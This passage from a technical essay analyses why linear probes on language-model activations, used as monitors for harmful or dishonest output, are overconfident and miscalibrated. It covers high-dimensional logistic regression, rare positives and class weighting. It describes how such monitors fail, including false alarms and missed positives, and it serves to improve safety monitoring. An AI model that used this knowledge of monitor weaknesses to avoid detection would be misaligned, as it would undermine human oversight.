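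In the proportional regime, the statistic instead follows that distribution multiplied by κτ²/s. Sur, Chen and Candès proved this for labels without signal in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017), and Sur and Candès extended it to any signal strength for which a finite fit exists. The statistic is twice the loss difference, which is approximately (κ/s) ŵⱼ², the curvature of the loss times the squared coefficient. With γ² = 5, the classical curvature is 0.141 and the classical variance of the coefficient is 7.1, so their product is 1. At d/n = 0.1, the curvature falls to 0.104 but the variance rises to 11.2, so the product is 1.17.

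At d/n = 0.2 the factor is about 1.49. An irrelevant coordinate then passes the threshold of 3.84 as often as an ordinary chi-square variable exceeds 2.58, which is nearly 11% of the time. The simulations match this closely. The table shows how often irrelevant coordinates had p-values below various levels.

| Level | d/n = 0.2, γ² = 5, classical test | d/n = 0.3, no signal, classical test | Same, with Bartlett correction | Same, with rescaled chi-square |
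|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.77% | 11.10% | 6.96% | 5.01% |
| 1% | 3.34% | 3.64% | 1.70% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.63% | 0.75% | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.136% | 0.158% | 0.034% | 0.010% |

The relative error is largest at the strict cutoffs researchers use when testing many coordinates at once. Among 4,000 irrelevant coordinates, a cutoff of 0.01% should produce 0.4 false discoveries on average, but at the rate in the first column it produces more than five. Someone searching for the coordinates that encode deception could therefore publish several unrelated ones.

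The other common test, which divides each coefficient by its standard error, fails by almost the same amount. With correlated coordinates, a d/n of 0.2 and the same signal strength, Zhao and colleagues found that 10.73% of p-values for irrelevant coordinates fell below 5% with this test, compared with 10.76% with the likelihood-ratio test. The problem also begins well before d is proportional to n. *Nonuniformity of P-values Can Occur Early in Diverging Dimensions*, as summarized by Sur and colleagues, shows that the usual normal approximation for a single coefficient fails, even without signal, once d grows faster than n^(2/3).

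These failures also occur with real data. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a logistic model to predict glaucoma from 1,855 genetic variants in 10,134 people, a d/n of 0.18. Most were random variants with no known link to the disease, and the standard p-values for these variants were skewed much as in the simulations. They also estimated an inflation factor of 1.40 on a heart disease dataset, where even a tiny model with 20 predictors had only about seven examples per predictor, or 136 training examples in total.

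### Small-sample corrections

Statisticians have long known that logistic regression is biased in small samples and have developed corrections. The Bartlett correction divides the likelihood-ratio statistic by 1 + a/n, where a is chosen to bring the statistic's average closer to the chi-square value. The derivation holds d fixed and ignores terms that shrink like 1/n². When d grows with n, some of these terms depend on d/n and don't shrink. In the table, the correction removes about two thirds of the excess false positives at the 5% level, but at the 0.01% level irrelevant coordinates still pass the test more than three times as often as they should.

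A correction to the coefficients themselves works better than its classical justification would suggest. In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed adding a term to the log-likelihood,

½ ln det(XᵀWX)

where X is the matrix of activations and W is a diagonal matrix with the values p(1 − p). The determinant is largest when all predicted probabilities are 50%, and it falls to zero as the coefficients go to infinity. The added term therefore counteracts inflation. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that the resulting estimate is always finite, even for separable data, as long as X has full rank.

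Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, measured the remaining bias at 100 combinations of d/n, signal strength and intercept, with 2,000 examples each. At the 22 combinations where an ordinary finite fit exists, the average slope was 1.016, so the correction had removed nearly all the inflation. When the data are separable, the correction shrinks the coefficients too much. By their fitted formula, the corrected coefficients are about 40% of their true size at d/n = 0.5 and γ = 5. The general pattern is a conjecture that they support with simulations.

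Firth's correction is therefore a reasonable way to remove average inflation when d is well below n. But the usual inference is still not valid, because, as Kosmidis and Firth point out, confidence intervals built from the corrected estimate and its standard error always fail for some sufficiently large true coefficients. The method also doesn't work for probes with more dimensions than examples, because the determinant is then zero whatever the coefficients are.

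### When d exceeds n

The Sur and Candès theory does not apply directly to the many language-model probes that have more dimensions than examples. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* stresses the same limitation, that this kind of theory needs data that are not linearly separable. Kale's compressed probes may satisfy this condition, but Khatri's sentiment probe probably doesn't.

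Software may not warn the user of this. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of basketball teams from 262 games, in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of theirs. The best-fitting coefficient for Philadelphia is minus infinity, but R reported −19.24 with a standard error of 845 and gave no error message. Taken at face value, this output provides no evidence that Philadelphia was weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. The classical p-value is far too large here, although it tends to be too small when the data are not separable.

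The noise in the direction does carry over to separable data. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when the coordinates are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the fitted vector is a multiple of the true vector plus a perpendicular part with a uniformly random direction. Rotating the data around the true direction leaves the learning problem unchanged, so every perpendicular direction is equally likely. The same reasoning applies to a probe with a ridge penalty and to the maximum-margin solution, because rotation changes neither the penalty nor the margin.

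The random part can be large even in an accurate probe. The earlier classifier scores examples along the difference between the two class averages. The cosine of the angle between this direction and the true one is approximately μ / √(μ² + d/n), where μ is again the distance of each class average from the ideal boundary. With 4,096 dimensions and 600 examples, the angle is 69° and the accuracy is 64% when μ = 1. When μ = 3, the classifier is right 99% of the time, but its direction is still 41° from the true one.

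The scale of the coefficients, by contrast, becomes arbitrary because it also depends on the ridge penalty or the number of training steps. The ratio d/n and the signal strength γ therefore no longer determine an inflation factor on their own.

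## How does coefficient error turn into overconfident scores?

Inflated coefficients make scores too extreme, just as tripling every logit did in the earlier example. Coefficient noise also makes scores overconfident. It raises the logits of new examples as often as it lowers them, but the examples with the highest scores are disproportionately those whose logits it raised, so their true probabilities are lower than their scores suggest. In simulations by Sur and Candès, many examples with a true probability below one half got a score close to 0, even when the true probability was far from 0. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) derived a formula for the size of the effect in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*.

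### The calibration formula

Take a new example with Gaussian features. Its true logit u and the probe's logit t are weighted sums of the same coordinates, so together they follow a bivariate normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of u is the signal strength γ. The standard deviation of t, written R, follows from the inflation factor α and the coefficient noise τ:

R² = α²γ² + κτ²

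The correlation between u and t is cos θ, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true direction. The probe's logit therefore determines part of the true logit and leaves the rest random:

u = γ cos θ · (t/R) + γ sin θ · Z

Here Z is a standard normal variable independent of t. Among examples with the same probe logit t, the true logit is thus normal with mean t·γ·cos θ/R and standard deviation γ·sin θ. The fraction of positives among them is the average of the sigmoid over this distribution:

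P(y = 1 | t) = E[ σ( t·γ·cos θ/R + γ·sin θ·Z ) ]

The formula is exact for Gaussian features and holds for any coefficient vector. Choosing between an unpenalized fit, a ridge penalty and early stopping changes only the values of R and θ. In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) use the same relationship for correlated features, measuring the angle with the features' covariance.

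If R equals γ and θ is zero, the formula reduces to σ(t) and the probe is calibrated. The probe is overconfident when R is too large or the direction is wrong. If the direction is right but R is twice γ, every true logit is half the probe's. A wrong direction shrinks the average true logit by the factor cos θ and spreads the true logits out. This spread lowers the probability further, because the sigmoid flattens at high logits. For example, a logit of 2 gives 88%, but an equal mixture of logits 0 and 4 gives only 74%.

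### What a score of 0.95 means

The earlier simulations with five examples per dimension had κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, for which the theory gives α = 1.499 and τ = 4.744. The spread and the angle are then

R² = 1.499² × 5 + 0.2 × 4.744² = 11.24 + 4.50 = 15.74, so R = 3.97

cos θ = αγ/R = 1.499 × 2.236 / 3.97 = 0.845, so θ = 32° and sin θ = 0.535

The true logits have a standard deviation of only 2.24, so the probe's logits are spread 77% too widely. Given a probe logit t, the true logit has

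mean = t × 2.236 × 0.845 / 3.97 = 0.476 t

standard deviation = 2.236 × 0.535 = 1.20

A score of 0.95 corresponds to a logit of 2.94, so the average true logit is 1.40. The sigmoid of 1.40 is 0.80, and averaging over the spread of 1.20 lowers this to 0.75. To check the last step, we can approximate the sigmoid by a normal distribution function, σ(x) ≈ Φ(√(π/8) x), as Li and Sur do. The average is then roughly σ(1.40 / √(1 + π × 1.20²/8)) = σ(1.12), which is also about 0.75.

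The next table applies the same calculation to other scores and to ten examples per dimension, where α = 1.168 and τ = 3.35.

| Probe's score | Fraction positive at d/n = 0.1 | Fraction positive at d/n = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

At d/n = 0.2, a probe score of 0.99 should mean one error in 100, but the actual rate is 15 in 100. The probe also gives 23% of all examples a score above 0.95, while only 9% have a true probability that high.

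Neither the inflated scale R nor the error in direction accounts for the whole gap alone. If the direction were perfect but R were still 3.97, examples scored 0.95 would be positive 84% of the time. If R equalled γ but the direction were still 32° off, they would be positive 88% of the time. Dividing the coefficients by α removes their bias, but examples scored 0.95 are still positive only 84% of the time.

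These fractions are averages over examples whose true probabilities vary widely. About two thirds of the examples scored 0.95 have a true probability between 0.55 and 0.93, and they can't be told apart by their score. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) stress in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* that calibration only concerns the average at each score. Li and Sur prove that no other function of the probe's logit comes closer to the true probabilities than the formula's output, and *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) derives the same property for a penalized model with an intercept. Rescaling the scores can therefore restore calibration, but it can't recover the information lost to error in the probe's direction.

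### When overconfidence is certain

Before this work, researchers mostly attributed overconfidence to models large enough to memorize their training data. Bai and colleagues cite an image classifier with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. They proved that logistic regression is overconfident even with far more examples than dimensions and a correct model. Their theorem assumes independent Gaussian features, labels that follow a logistic model, and a fit without a penalty. If d/n is below some limit that depends only on γ, then in the proportional regime:

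- Every score above one half is too high, and by symmetry every score below one half is too low.
- For small d/n, the gap at each score is approximately proportional to d/n.

Classical theory, with d fixed, predicts that the calibration error at a given score is about equally likely to be positive or negative and shrinks like 1/√n. In the proportional regime, however, the error has a definite direction and doesn't vanish.

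The proof expands the formula for small d/n. Let a be the rate at which α rises above 1 as d/n increases, and let τ₀ be the classical coefficient noise. The gap between the score and the true fraction is then approximately

(d/n) × [ t σ′(t) (a + τ₀²/γ²) − ½ σ″(t) τ₀² ]

where σ′ and σ″ are the slope and curvature of the sigmoid. The term with σ′ reflects the fact that the average true logit is smaller than t, and the term with σ″ reflects the averaging over the spread. For γ² = 5, a is about 1.3 and τ₀ is 2.66, so at a score of 0.95 the two terms contribute 0.38 and 0.15. With 100 examples per dimension, the gap is about 0.005. With ten, the approximation gives 0.05, while the full formula gives 0.08, so the gap grows faster than proportionally once d/n is no longer small.

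The proof requires small d/n, but the effect doesn't seem to. Because α is greater than 1, the average true logit is smaller than the probe's logit, and averaging over the spread can only bring the probability closer to one half.

Bai and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data with 100 dimensions, γ = 1 and between 400 and 10,000 examples, so d/n ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. They fitted probes to five datasets at each size. The probes were overconfident at every ratio, more so at higher ones, and the average calibration curves were almost identical to the predictions. This match mainly confirms the predicted values of R and θ, because the curves were calculated from the exact formula, not measured on test examples. At the lowest ratio the effect is small. In theory, about 94% of examples with a score of 0.95 are positive.

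Bai and colleagues also tested for overconfidence on photographs, without relying on Gaussian features. They trained a multi-class logistic regression on five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, using 25,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, a d/n of 0.12. The classifier was overconfident on 5,000 test images, possibly because a linear model of pixels describes photographs poorly. To test this, they drew new random labels from the fitted model, which made the logistic model correct by construction, and trained again. The overconfidence got worse, so a wrong model can't be the only cause.

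### An exception, and why the sigmoid is not one

Overconfidence does not follow from high dimension alone. It also depends on the link function, which turns the true logit into a probability. Bai and colleagues constructed a link function for which a correctly specified fit is underconfident at some scores. For logits between −2π and 2π it is very close to

½ + (z − sin z) / 4π

and outside that range it is practically 0 or 1. This curve is flat at z = 0 and gets steeper as z moves away from zero. Where a curve is getting steeper, averaging over a spread of logits raises the probability instead of lowering it. The fitted coefficients are also slightly too small on average for this link when d/n is small and γ = 1. Together, these effects make the true fraction of positives higher than the score, but only for scores between 0.5 and about 0.511. Their simulations confirmed the effect in this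 narrow range.

The sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens as the logit moves away from zero, so averaging lowers the probability at every positive logit. Bai and colleagues prove that every smooth, symmetric link function with this shape produces overconfidence at all scores above one half when d/n is small. They also point out that no link function can produce underconfidence everywhere, because a probability can't exceed 1, so the curve must eventually flatten.

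In real data, the link is unknown and the sigmoid will be at least slightly wrong. Clarté and colleagues studied such a mismatch by fitting logistic regression to labels from a probit model, which uses the normal distribution function as its link. At a score of 0.75, the gap levelled off at about 0.001 as the number of examples per dimension grew, instead of vanishing. This is far smaller than the gaps in the table above, so a small error in the shape of the link matters much less than a shortage of examples.

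### Separable training data

In the same study, the simulated training data were separable when there were fewer than about 2.4 examples per dimension, as is the case for most language-model probes. Without a penalty, a score of 0.75 then corresponded to a true probability of 0.5, so it carried no information.

In the calibration formula, the factor γ·cos θ/R goes to zero on separable data because R goes to infinity, so the average true logit at any fixed score also goes to zero. With such large coefficients, an example must lie almost exactly on the boundary to get a score as moderate as 0.75. Nearly all other examples score close to 0 or 1, and the fraction of these scores on the right side is the probe's accuracy. A probe with 64% accuracy would assign near certainty to almost every example and be wrong 36% of the time.

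### Rankings and alarms

The true fraction of positives rises steadily with the probe's logit as long as the learned direction points at least roughly the right way (θ below 90°). Sorting examples by an overconfident score therefore gives the same order as sorting them by the corrected probability, and an error in R, like tripling the logits, doesn't change the ranking.

An error in the direction does change the order of the scores, because it adds a different random amount to each logit. In the worked example, the true coefficients would give an AUC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 79%, while the probe has an AUC of 0.81 and an accuracy of 73%.

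Most of this loss may be unavoidable with the available data. Clarté and colleagues compared logistic regression with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which averages over all coefficient vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the training data. In one setting with ten examples per dimension, logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% and the optimal classifier had 17.3%, while a classifier using the true coefficients would have had 14.8%. Logistic regression therefore ranked examples almost as well as the data allowed, although its probabilities were overconfident.

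Suppose a developer uses the probe from the worked example to flag any message scored above 0.95. Of 1,000 messages, half of them harmful, it flags about 198 harmful and 31 harmless ones. If the developer read the scores as probabilities, they would expect only about 3 harmless messages among those flagged. The false positive rate is therefore about 6%, ten times the 0.6% the developer would calculate from the scores. The developer would have to raise the threshold to 0.9994 to flag only scores at which at least 95% of messages are harmful.

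The developer can avoid the scale problem by choosing the threshold from the scores of known harmless messages, since any stretching of the logits shifts that threshold too. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a text detector rather than an activation probe, likewise says a threshold is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate it produces. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of 80,000 human-written documents, which gives a 1% false positive rate on similar documents.

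Changing the threshold can't correct an error in the probe's direction. With the same 31 false alarms, an alarm based on the true coefficients would catch about 274 of the 500 harmful messages instead of 198. The developer would see a lower detection rate, which only a better probe or more training data could improve.

Real probes can also rank answers usefully while giving unusable probabilities. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained probes to detect incorrect medical answers in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training set had 800 examples, a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 400 exam questions, so the hidden dimension was about three to five times the number of examples. The average AUC was 0.78 on held-out questions in the same textbook style, but the average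 gap between the scores and the observed frequencies, across all models and four writing styles, was 0.34. For comparison, a probe that scored every answer either 0 or 1 and was right 70% of the time would have a gap of 0.30.

For one of the models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. The probes were trained only on the textbook style, so high dimension isn't the only possible cause of these errors. But the gap was at least 0.19 for every model in every style, including textbook.

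Other probes don't fit this pattern. In a small-scale analysis, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports gaps of 0.010 or less for two linear probes on four kinds of text. This may be because the classes hardly overlap, in which case scores close to 0 and 1 are correct. Overconfidence alone also can't explain why the high-stakes monitor of McKenzie and colleagues mostly gave scores that were too low, because overconfidence makes low scores too low and high scores too high.

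## Why do rare positives make the problem worse?

The overconfidence calculations above assumed that positive and negative examples are equally common. Monitors look for rare events, so a developer may have thousands of harmless conversations and only a few dozen harmful ones. The ratio d/n then understates the difficulty, because n counts all examples when only the positives are scarce.

Rare positives cause some bias even with very few variables. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) showed that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of a rare event. In a simplified case where only the intercept is unknown, its estimate is too low by roughly 1/(2n₊), where n₊ is the number of positives. Extra negatives don't reduce this error. But with 50 positives, the error lowers a small probability by only about 1% of its value, which is far less harmful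 than having thousands of dimensions.

### Training logits and test logits

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, worked out how much more. They assume that each class is a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and that each class average lies at distance μ from the midpoint between them. They use the maximum-margin classifier, which unpenalized logistic regression converges to on separable data. They scale its coefficient vector to length 1, so a logit is a distance from the boundary. As before, the signed logit is the logit with its sign reversed for negative examples, so a signed logit below zero is a mistake.

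For new examples, the signed logits of each class are normal with standard deviation 1 and these averages:

positives: μ cos θ + b,  negatives: μ cos θ − b

Here θ is the angle between the learned and the true direction, and b is the intercept, which is below zero when positives are the minority. On the training set, the signed logit behaves like

max(M, s)

where s has the same normal distribution as for new examples and M is the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest training examples. Training therefore moves every example that would have been inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary to exactly the edge of the margin, and leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged. If the data are not separable, the shift is gradual instead of a sharp cut, and it follows the same proximal operator as in the theory of coefficient inflation.

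For illustration, Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 dimensions, 15% positives and μ = 1.75. The training data were separable, and more than half of the positives lay on the edge of the margin. Solving their equations for this setting gives an angle of 44°, an intercept of −0.60 and a margin of 0.94, which imply the following values.

| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
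| Average signed logit, new examples | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Average signed logit, training examples | 1.22 | 1.96 |
| Share of training examples moved to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Error rate, training examples | 0% | 0% |
| Error rate, new examples | 25% | 3% |

The positives lose more accuracy because both classes share a limit on how far training can move the logits. Averaged over all training examples, the squared shift cannot exceed (d/n) sin²θ, which is 0.19 here. If the boundary moves slightly towards the positives, every positive at the margin needs a larger shift and every negative at the margin needs a smaller one. The margin is widest where these two effects cancel, which happens when the positives' total shift equals the negatives'. With about 1,500 positives and 8,500 negatives, the average positive therefore shifts 5.7 times as far as the average negative. New positives get no such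 shift, so many fall on the wrong side of the boundary, which lies too close to their class.

Some of this gap between the classes comes from the imbalance itself, not the dimension. A classifier that used the true direction and minimized total errors would still miss 10% of positives while misclassifying only 1% of negatives. The next table applies the equations to other shares of positives, with the same 10,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions and μ.

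| Share of positives | Positives missed | Missed by the best possible classifier | AUC | Error rate in each class after moving the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.97 | 10% |
| 15% | 25% | 10% | 0.96 | 10% |
| 5% | 54% | 18% | 0.95 | 12% |
| 2% | 88% | 26% | 0.92 | 17% |

As positives become rarer, the classifier's ranking of examples worsens much more slowly than the share of positives it catches. With 200 positives and 4,000 dimensions, it misses 88% of new positives, but its AUC is still 0.92. Most of the misses therefore come from a badly placed boundary. The learned direction is also inaccurate, since the true direction would give an AUC of 0.99 however rare positives were.

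Lyu and colleagues also compared training and test logits on three real datasets, each time fitting only a linear classifier to fixed features:

- Gene activity in single cells: 2,000 dimensions, 953 examples and a minority class of 20%.
- CIFAR-10 photographs of deer and dogs, with features from the image network ResNet-18: 512 dimensions, 555 examples and a minority of 10%.
- IMDb film reviews, with features from the language model BERT: 768 dimensions, 6,377 examples and a minority of 2%, the negative reviews.

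In all three, the training logits looked like two normal distributions cut off at the margin, and the minority class had the lower test accuracy. The film-review case is the closest to an activation probe. Its d/n is only 0.12, but it has about six dimensions for every minority example. The comparison somewhat favours the theory, because both networks had already trained on other examples from the same datasets, which probably makes the classes tidier than in a typical probing problem.

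### Moving the boundary

Since the boundary is the main problem, one remedy is to move it. Margin rebalancing changes the training problem so that the margin on the positive side is r times as wide as on the negative side. Lyu and colleagues prove that on separable data this leaves the direction exactly as it was and only changes the intercept, to

b + M (r − 1)/(r + 1)

In the simulation with 15% positives, setting r = 4.4 moves the intercept from −0.60 to 0, and both classes then have an error rate of 10%. The best r grows roughly as one over the square root of the share of positives, unless that share is extremely small.

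Rebalancing has the same effect as training normally and then changing the threshold, so it can't improve the ranking, and the AUC stays at 0.96. It lowers the share of missed positives from 25% to 10% but raises the false positive rate from 3% to 10%. Because negatives are so common, the total error rate rises from 6% to 10%. This may still be worthwhile for a monitor, since a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm.

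Rebalancing matters most when the signal is moderate. Lyu and colleagues studied a second limit, in which positives become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. With a strong enough signal, the ordinary classifier makes almost no errors in either class. With a moderate signal, it misses nearly every positive, while a suitably rebalanced classifier misses almost none. With a weak signal, no choice of the rebalancing parameter r does better than guessing.

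Moving the boundary doesn't calibrate the scores. At the rebalanced boundary, positive and negative examples are equally likely to produce the observed logit, so the logit provides no evidence either way. The chance that such an example is positive is therefore the share of positives in the population. If that share is 2%, an example with a score of 50% has a 2% chance of being positive.

Lyu and colleagues found that the scores of rebalanced classifiers became more inflated as positives became rarer, both in simulations with 1,000 examples and 500 dimensions and in film reviews. They proved that the mean squared difference between score and outcome increases with rarer positives, a weaker signal or fewer examples per dimension. That measure mixes calibration with the ability to separate the classes. For calibration error alone, they observed the effect of rarity in simulations but did not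 prove it, and they checked the effects of signal and sample size numerically. The size of these errors depends on their choice to scale the coefficient vector to length 1. A logistic probe with a different penalty would have a different scale, but its scores would still need to account for how rare positives are.

### A handful of positives

If probes still rank examples fairly well when classes are imbalanced, a developer with very few positives should keep all the negatives instead of discarding most of them to balance the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this by comparing probes trained on 1 to 10 positives and all the negatives with probes trained on equal numbers of each. The tasks were detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negatives, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark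 whose prompts pressure a model to contradict its beliefs.

The table shows the average advantage of keeping all the negatives, for the five probe designs with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Task | Positives | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
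| MASK | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The gain in AUC almost disappears once there are 50 or more positives, but the gain in recall on MASK does not. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the benefit was unclear even with 1 to 10 positives, where AUC rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, both fell. A probe trained with extra negatives from one source may thus learn what is unusual about that source.

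These results don't contradict the theory of Lyu and colleagues, because the balanced training sets were also much smaller. With five positives, the comparison is between 10 examples and 1,755. The classifier that scores along the difference between the two class averages shows how much the extra negatives can contribute. The noise variance in each coordinate of that difference is proportional to

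1/n₊ + 1/n₋

where n₋ is the number of negatives. For five of each, the sum is 0.40. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.20, the same as for ten of each. Unlimited negatives are therefore worth about as much as doubling a balanced dataset, and after that only more positives help. Five negatives per positive already achieve 80% of this reduction. That fits the advice of King and Zeng, who rarely recommend collecting more than two to five times as many negatives as positives when negatives cost money. Monitors get harmless examples almost for free, so the limit matters less for them.

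Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried to make more positives by giving GPT-4o mini the real spam emails and asking for new ones. For the five best designs, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling worked best. Performance generally fell with 10 or 20 times as many positives, especially when the model had only a few real emails to work from.

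One likely reason is that some of the synthetic emails were very similar, as a human review found, so a probe could learn GPT-4o mini's style instead of the features of spam. Performance fell most for probes that compare an example with the two class averages, since many similar emails can pull an average away from its true position. Spam is easy for a language model to imitate. Tyagi and Heimersheim doubt that synthetic examples would be as useful for misaligned behaviour, because a model may not be able to write convincing examples and developers may not be able to check them.

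In the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to need fewer positives for the same performance, with some exceptions, even though they generally have more activation dimensions. A clearer representation of the concept can apparently outweigh a higher d/n.

Tyagi and Heimersheim measured ranking but not calibration, and their test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives. This balance doesn't affect AUC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, because both measures treat the classes separately. But the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common positives are. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a probe that catches every harmful message at a 1% false positive rate also flags about ten harmless messages for each harmful one, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

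### Correcting for the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated probe gives wrong probabilities when positives are rarer in use than in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an example is positive are the product of two factors. The first is the odds set by the base rate, which is the share of positives among the examples being scored. The second is how much more likely the example's activations are under the positive class than under the negative one. Only the first factor changes when positives become rarer.

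If a probe calibrated on a balanced dataset gives an example a score of 0.95, the odds that the example is positive are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. With equal classes the base-rate odds are 1 to 1, so the factor of 19 comes entirely from the evidence. If only one case in 1,000 is positive, the base-rate odds are 1 to 999, and the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%.

King and Zeng give the same correction as a change to the intercept:

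corrected b = b − ln[ ((1 − q)/q) × (s/(1 − s)) ]

Here q is the share of positives in the population and s is their share in the training set. For s = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the subtracted term is ln 999, or 6.9. The score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Subtracting the term gives −3.96, which again corresponds to a probability of 1.9%. The next table shows other cases.

| Score after balanced training | Base rate 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
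|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction shifts every logit equally, so it matters only when someone reads the score as a probability or uses a fixed cutoff such as 0.95.

It also assumes that the scores were calibrated to begin with. In the earlier example with five training examples per dimension, only 75% of examples scored 0.95 were positive. That score therefore multiplies the odds by 3, not 19, and with one positive in 1,000 the true probability is 0.3% instead of 1.9%. For a score of 0.99, where 85% were positive, it is about 0.6% instead of 9%. Overconfidence that looks moderate on a balanced test set can become a sixteenfold error for rare events. Changing the intercept can't fix this, because overconfidence also makes the logits too spread out.

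The other assumption is that each class looks the same in training and in use. King and Zeng warn against taking the two classes from different sources, such as cancer patients from a hospital and healthy people from the general population. A model fitted to those data would partly learn who seeks medical care. A probe trained on harmful prompts written by testers and harmless prompts from ordinary users would likewise partly learn who wrote the prompt, and no base-rate correction can fix that.

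### Class weights and resampling

Many developers balance the classes without discarding data, by giving positives a larger weight in the loss. Suppose a fraction p of the examples with certain activations are positive, and each positive counts v times. If the probe scores these examples q̂, their expected loss is

−v p ln q̂ − (1 − p) ln(1 − q̂)

This is smallest when q̂/(1 − q̂) = v p/(1 − p). The weight therefore multiplies the odds by v, which adds ln v to the logit.

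Tyagi and Heimersheim used scikit-learn's balanced setting, which sets v to the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, v is 350, so an example whose probability should be 0.3%, the share of positives in the training set, gets a score of 50%. In principle, the scores are the same as after training on balanced classes, so the table above applies to them.

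Weights can also build the right base rate into training. King and Zeng describe weighting each class by its share in the population divided by its share in the sample. For a balanced training set and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, positives get a weight of 0.002 and negatives 1.998. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) shows that such weights are equivalent to the standard way of adjusting probabilities for the base rate.

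Resampling, which repeats positives or discards negatives until the classes are equal, distorts the probabilities in the same way as balanced weights. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated datasets with 2,500 or 5,000 patients and at most 24 variables. Balancing did not systematically improve AUC. When 1% of patients were positive, the logits had to be lowered by at least 4.5 to restore the right average predicted probability, close to the theoretical ln 99 ≈ 4.6. After this correction, the average was nearly right in all but one setting.

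The exception shows what can happen in high dimensions. With 2,500 patients, 1% positives and 24 variables, discarding negatives to balance the classes left about 25 patients in each, reducing the number of patients per variable from about 100 to about two. The remaining data were often separable, and unpenalized logistic regression failed to converge. By Cover's formula, even 50 randomly labeled examples have a one-half chance of being separable by a model with 24 coefficients and an intercept.

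The findings on AUC and calibration also hold for real patients. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of resampling on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. None improved AUC, which fell by 0.002 to 0.01 on average, and all made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

On separable data, example weights may not produce the shift that the formula predicts. Multiplying a positive example's loss by v has nearly the same effect as lowering its signed logit by ln v. For v = 350 that is 5.9, a large change early in training. But without a penalty the logits grow without limit, so a fixed change of 5.9 eventually stops affecting the direction and the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent converge to the same maximum-margin solution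 with or without example weights. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, found that adjusting the intercepts after training does help the minority class in this situation.

A developer who has trained with weights therefore can't safely assume that subtracting ln v will undo their effect. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, measured the problem in product recommendation, with a separate decision-tree model for each of 24 products. Large weights reduced a measure of ranking quality across products from 0.81 to 0.12. The theoretical shift accounted for only 23% of that loss, compared with 98% of the loss for a neural network on the same data. Reversing the shift by formula did not repair the tree models' ranking, because many scores had reached exactly 1. Refitting each product's scores to held-out labelled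 data brought the measure back to 0.78.

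## Do real activations behave as the theory assumes?

The theory of inflated coefficients and overconfident scores makes four assumptions about the data:

- The activation vectors follow a Gaussian distribution.
- The examples are independent of one another.
- The log-odds of a positive label are a linear function of the activations, as in a logistic model.
- The directions that carry the signal have the same variance as the others. An unpenalized fit doesn't need this, because rescaling a direction changes its coefficient but not the logits. With a ridge penalty it matters.

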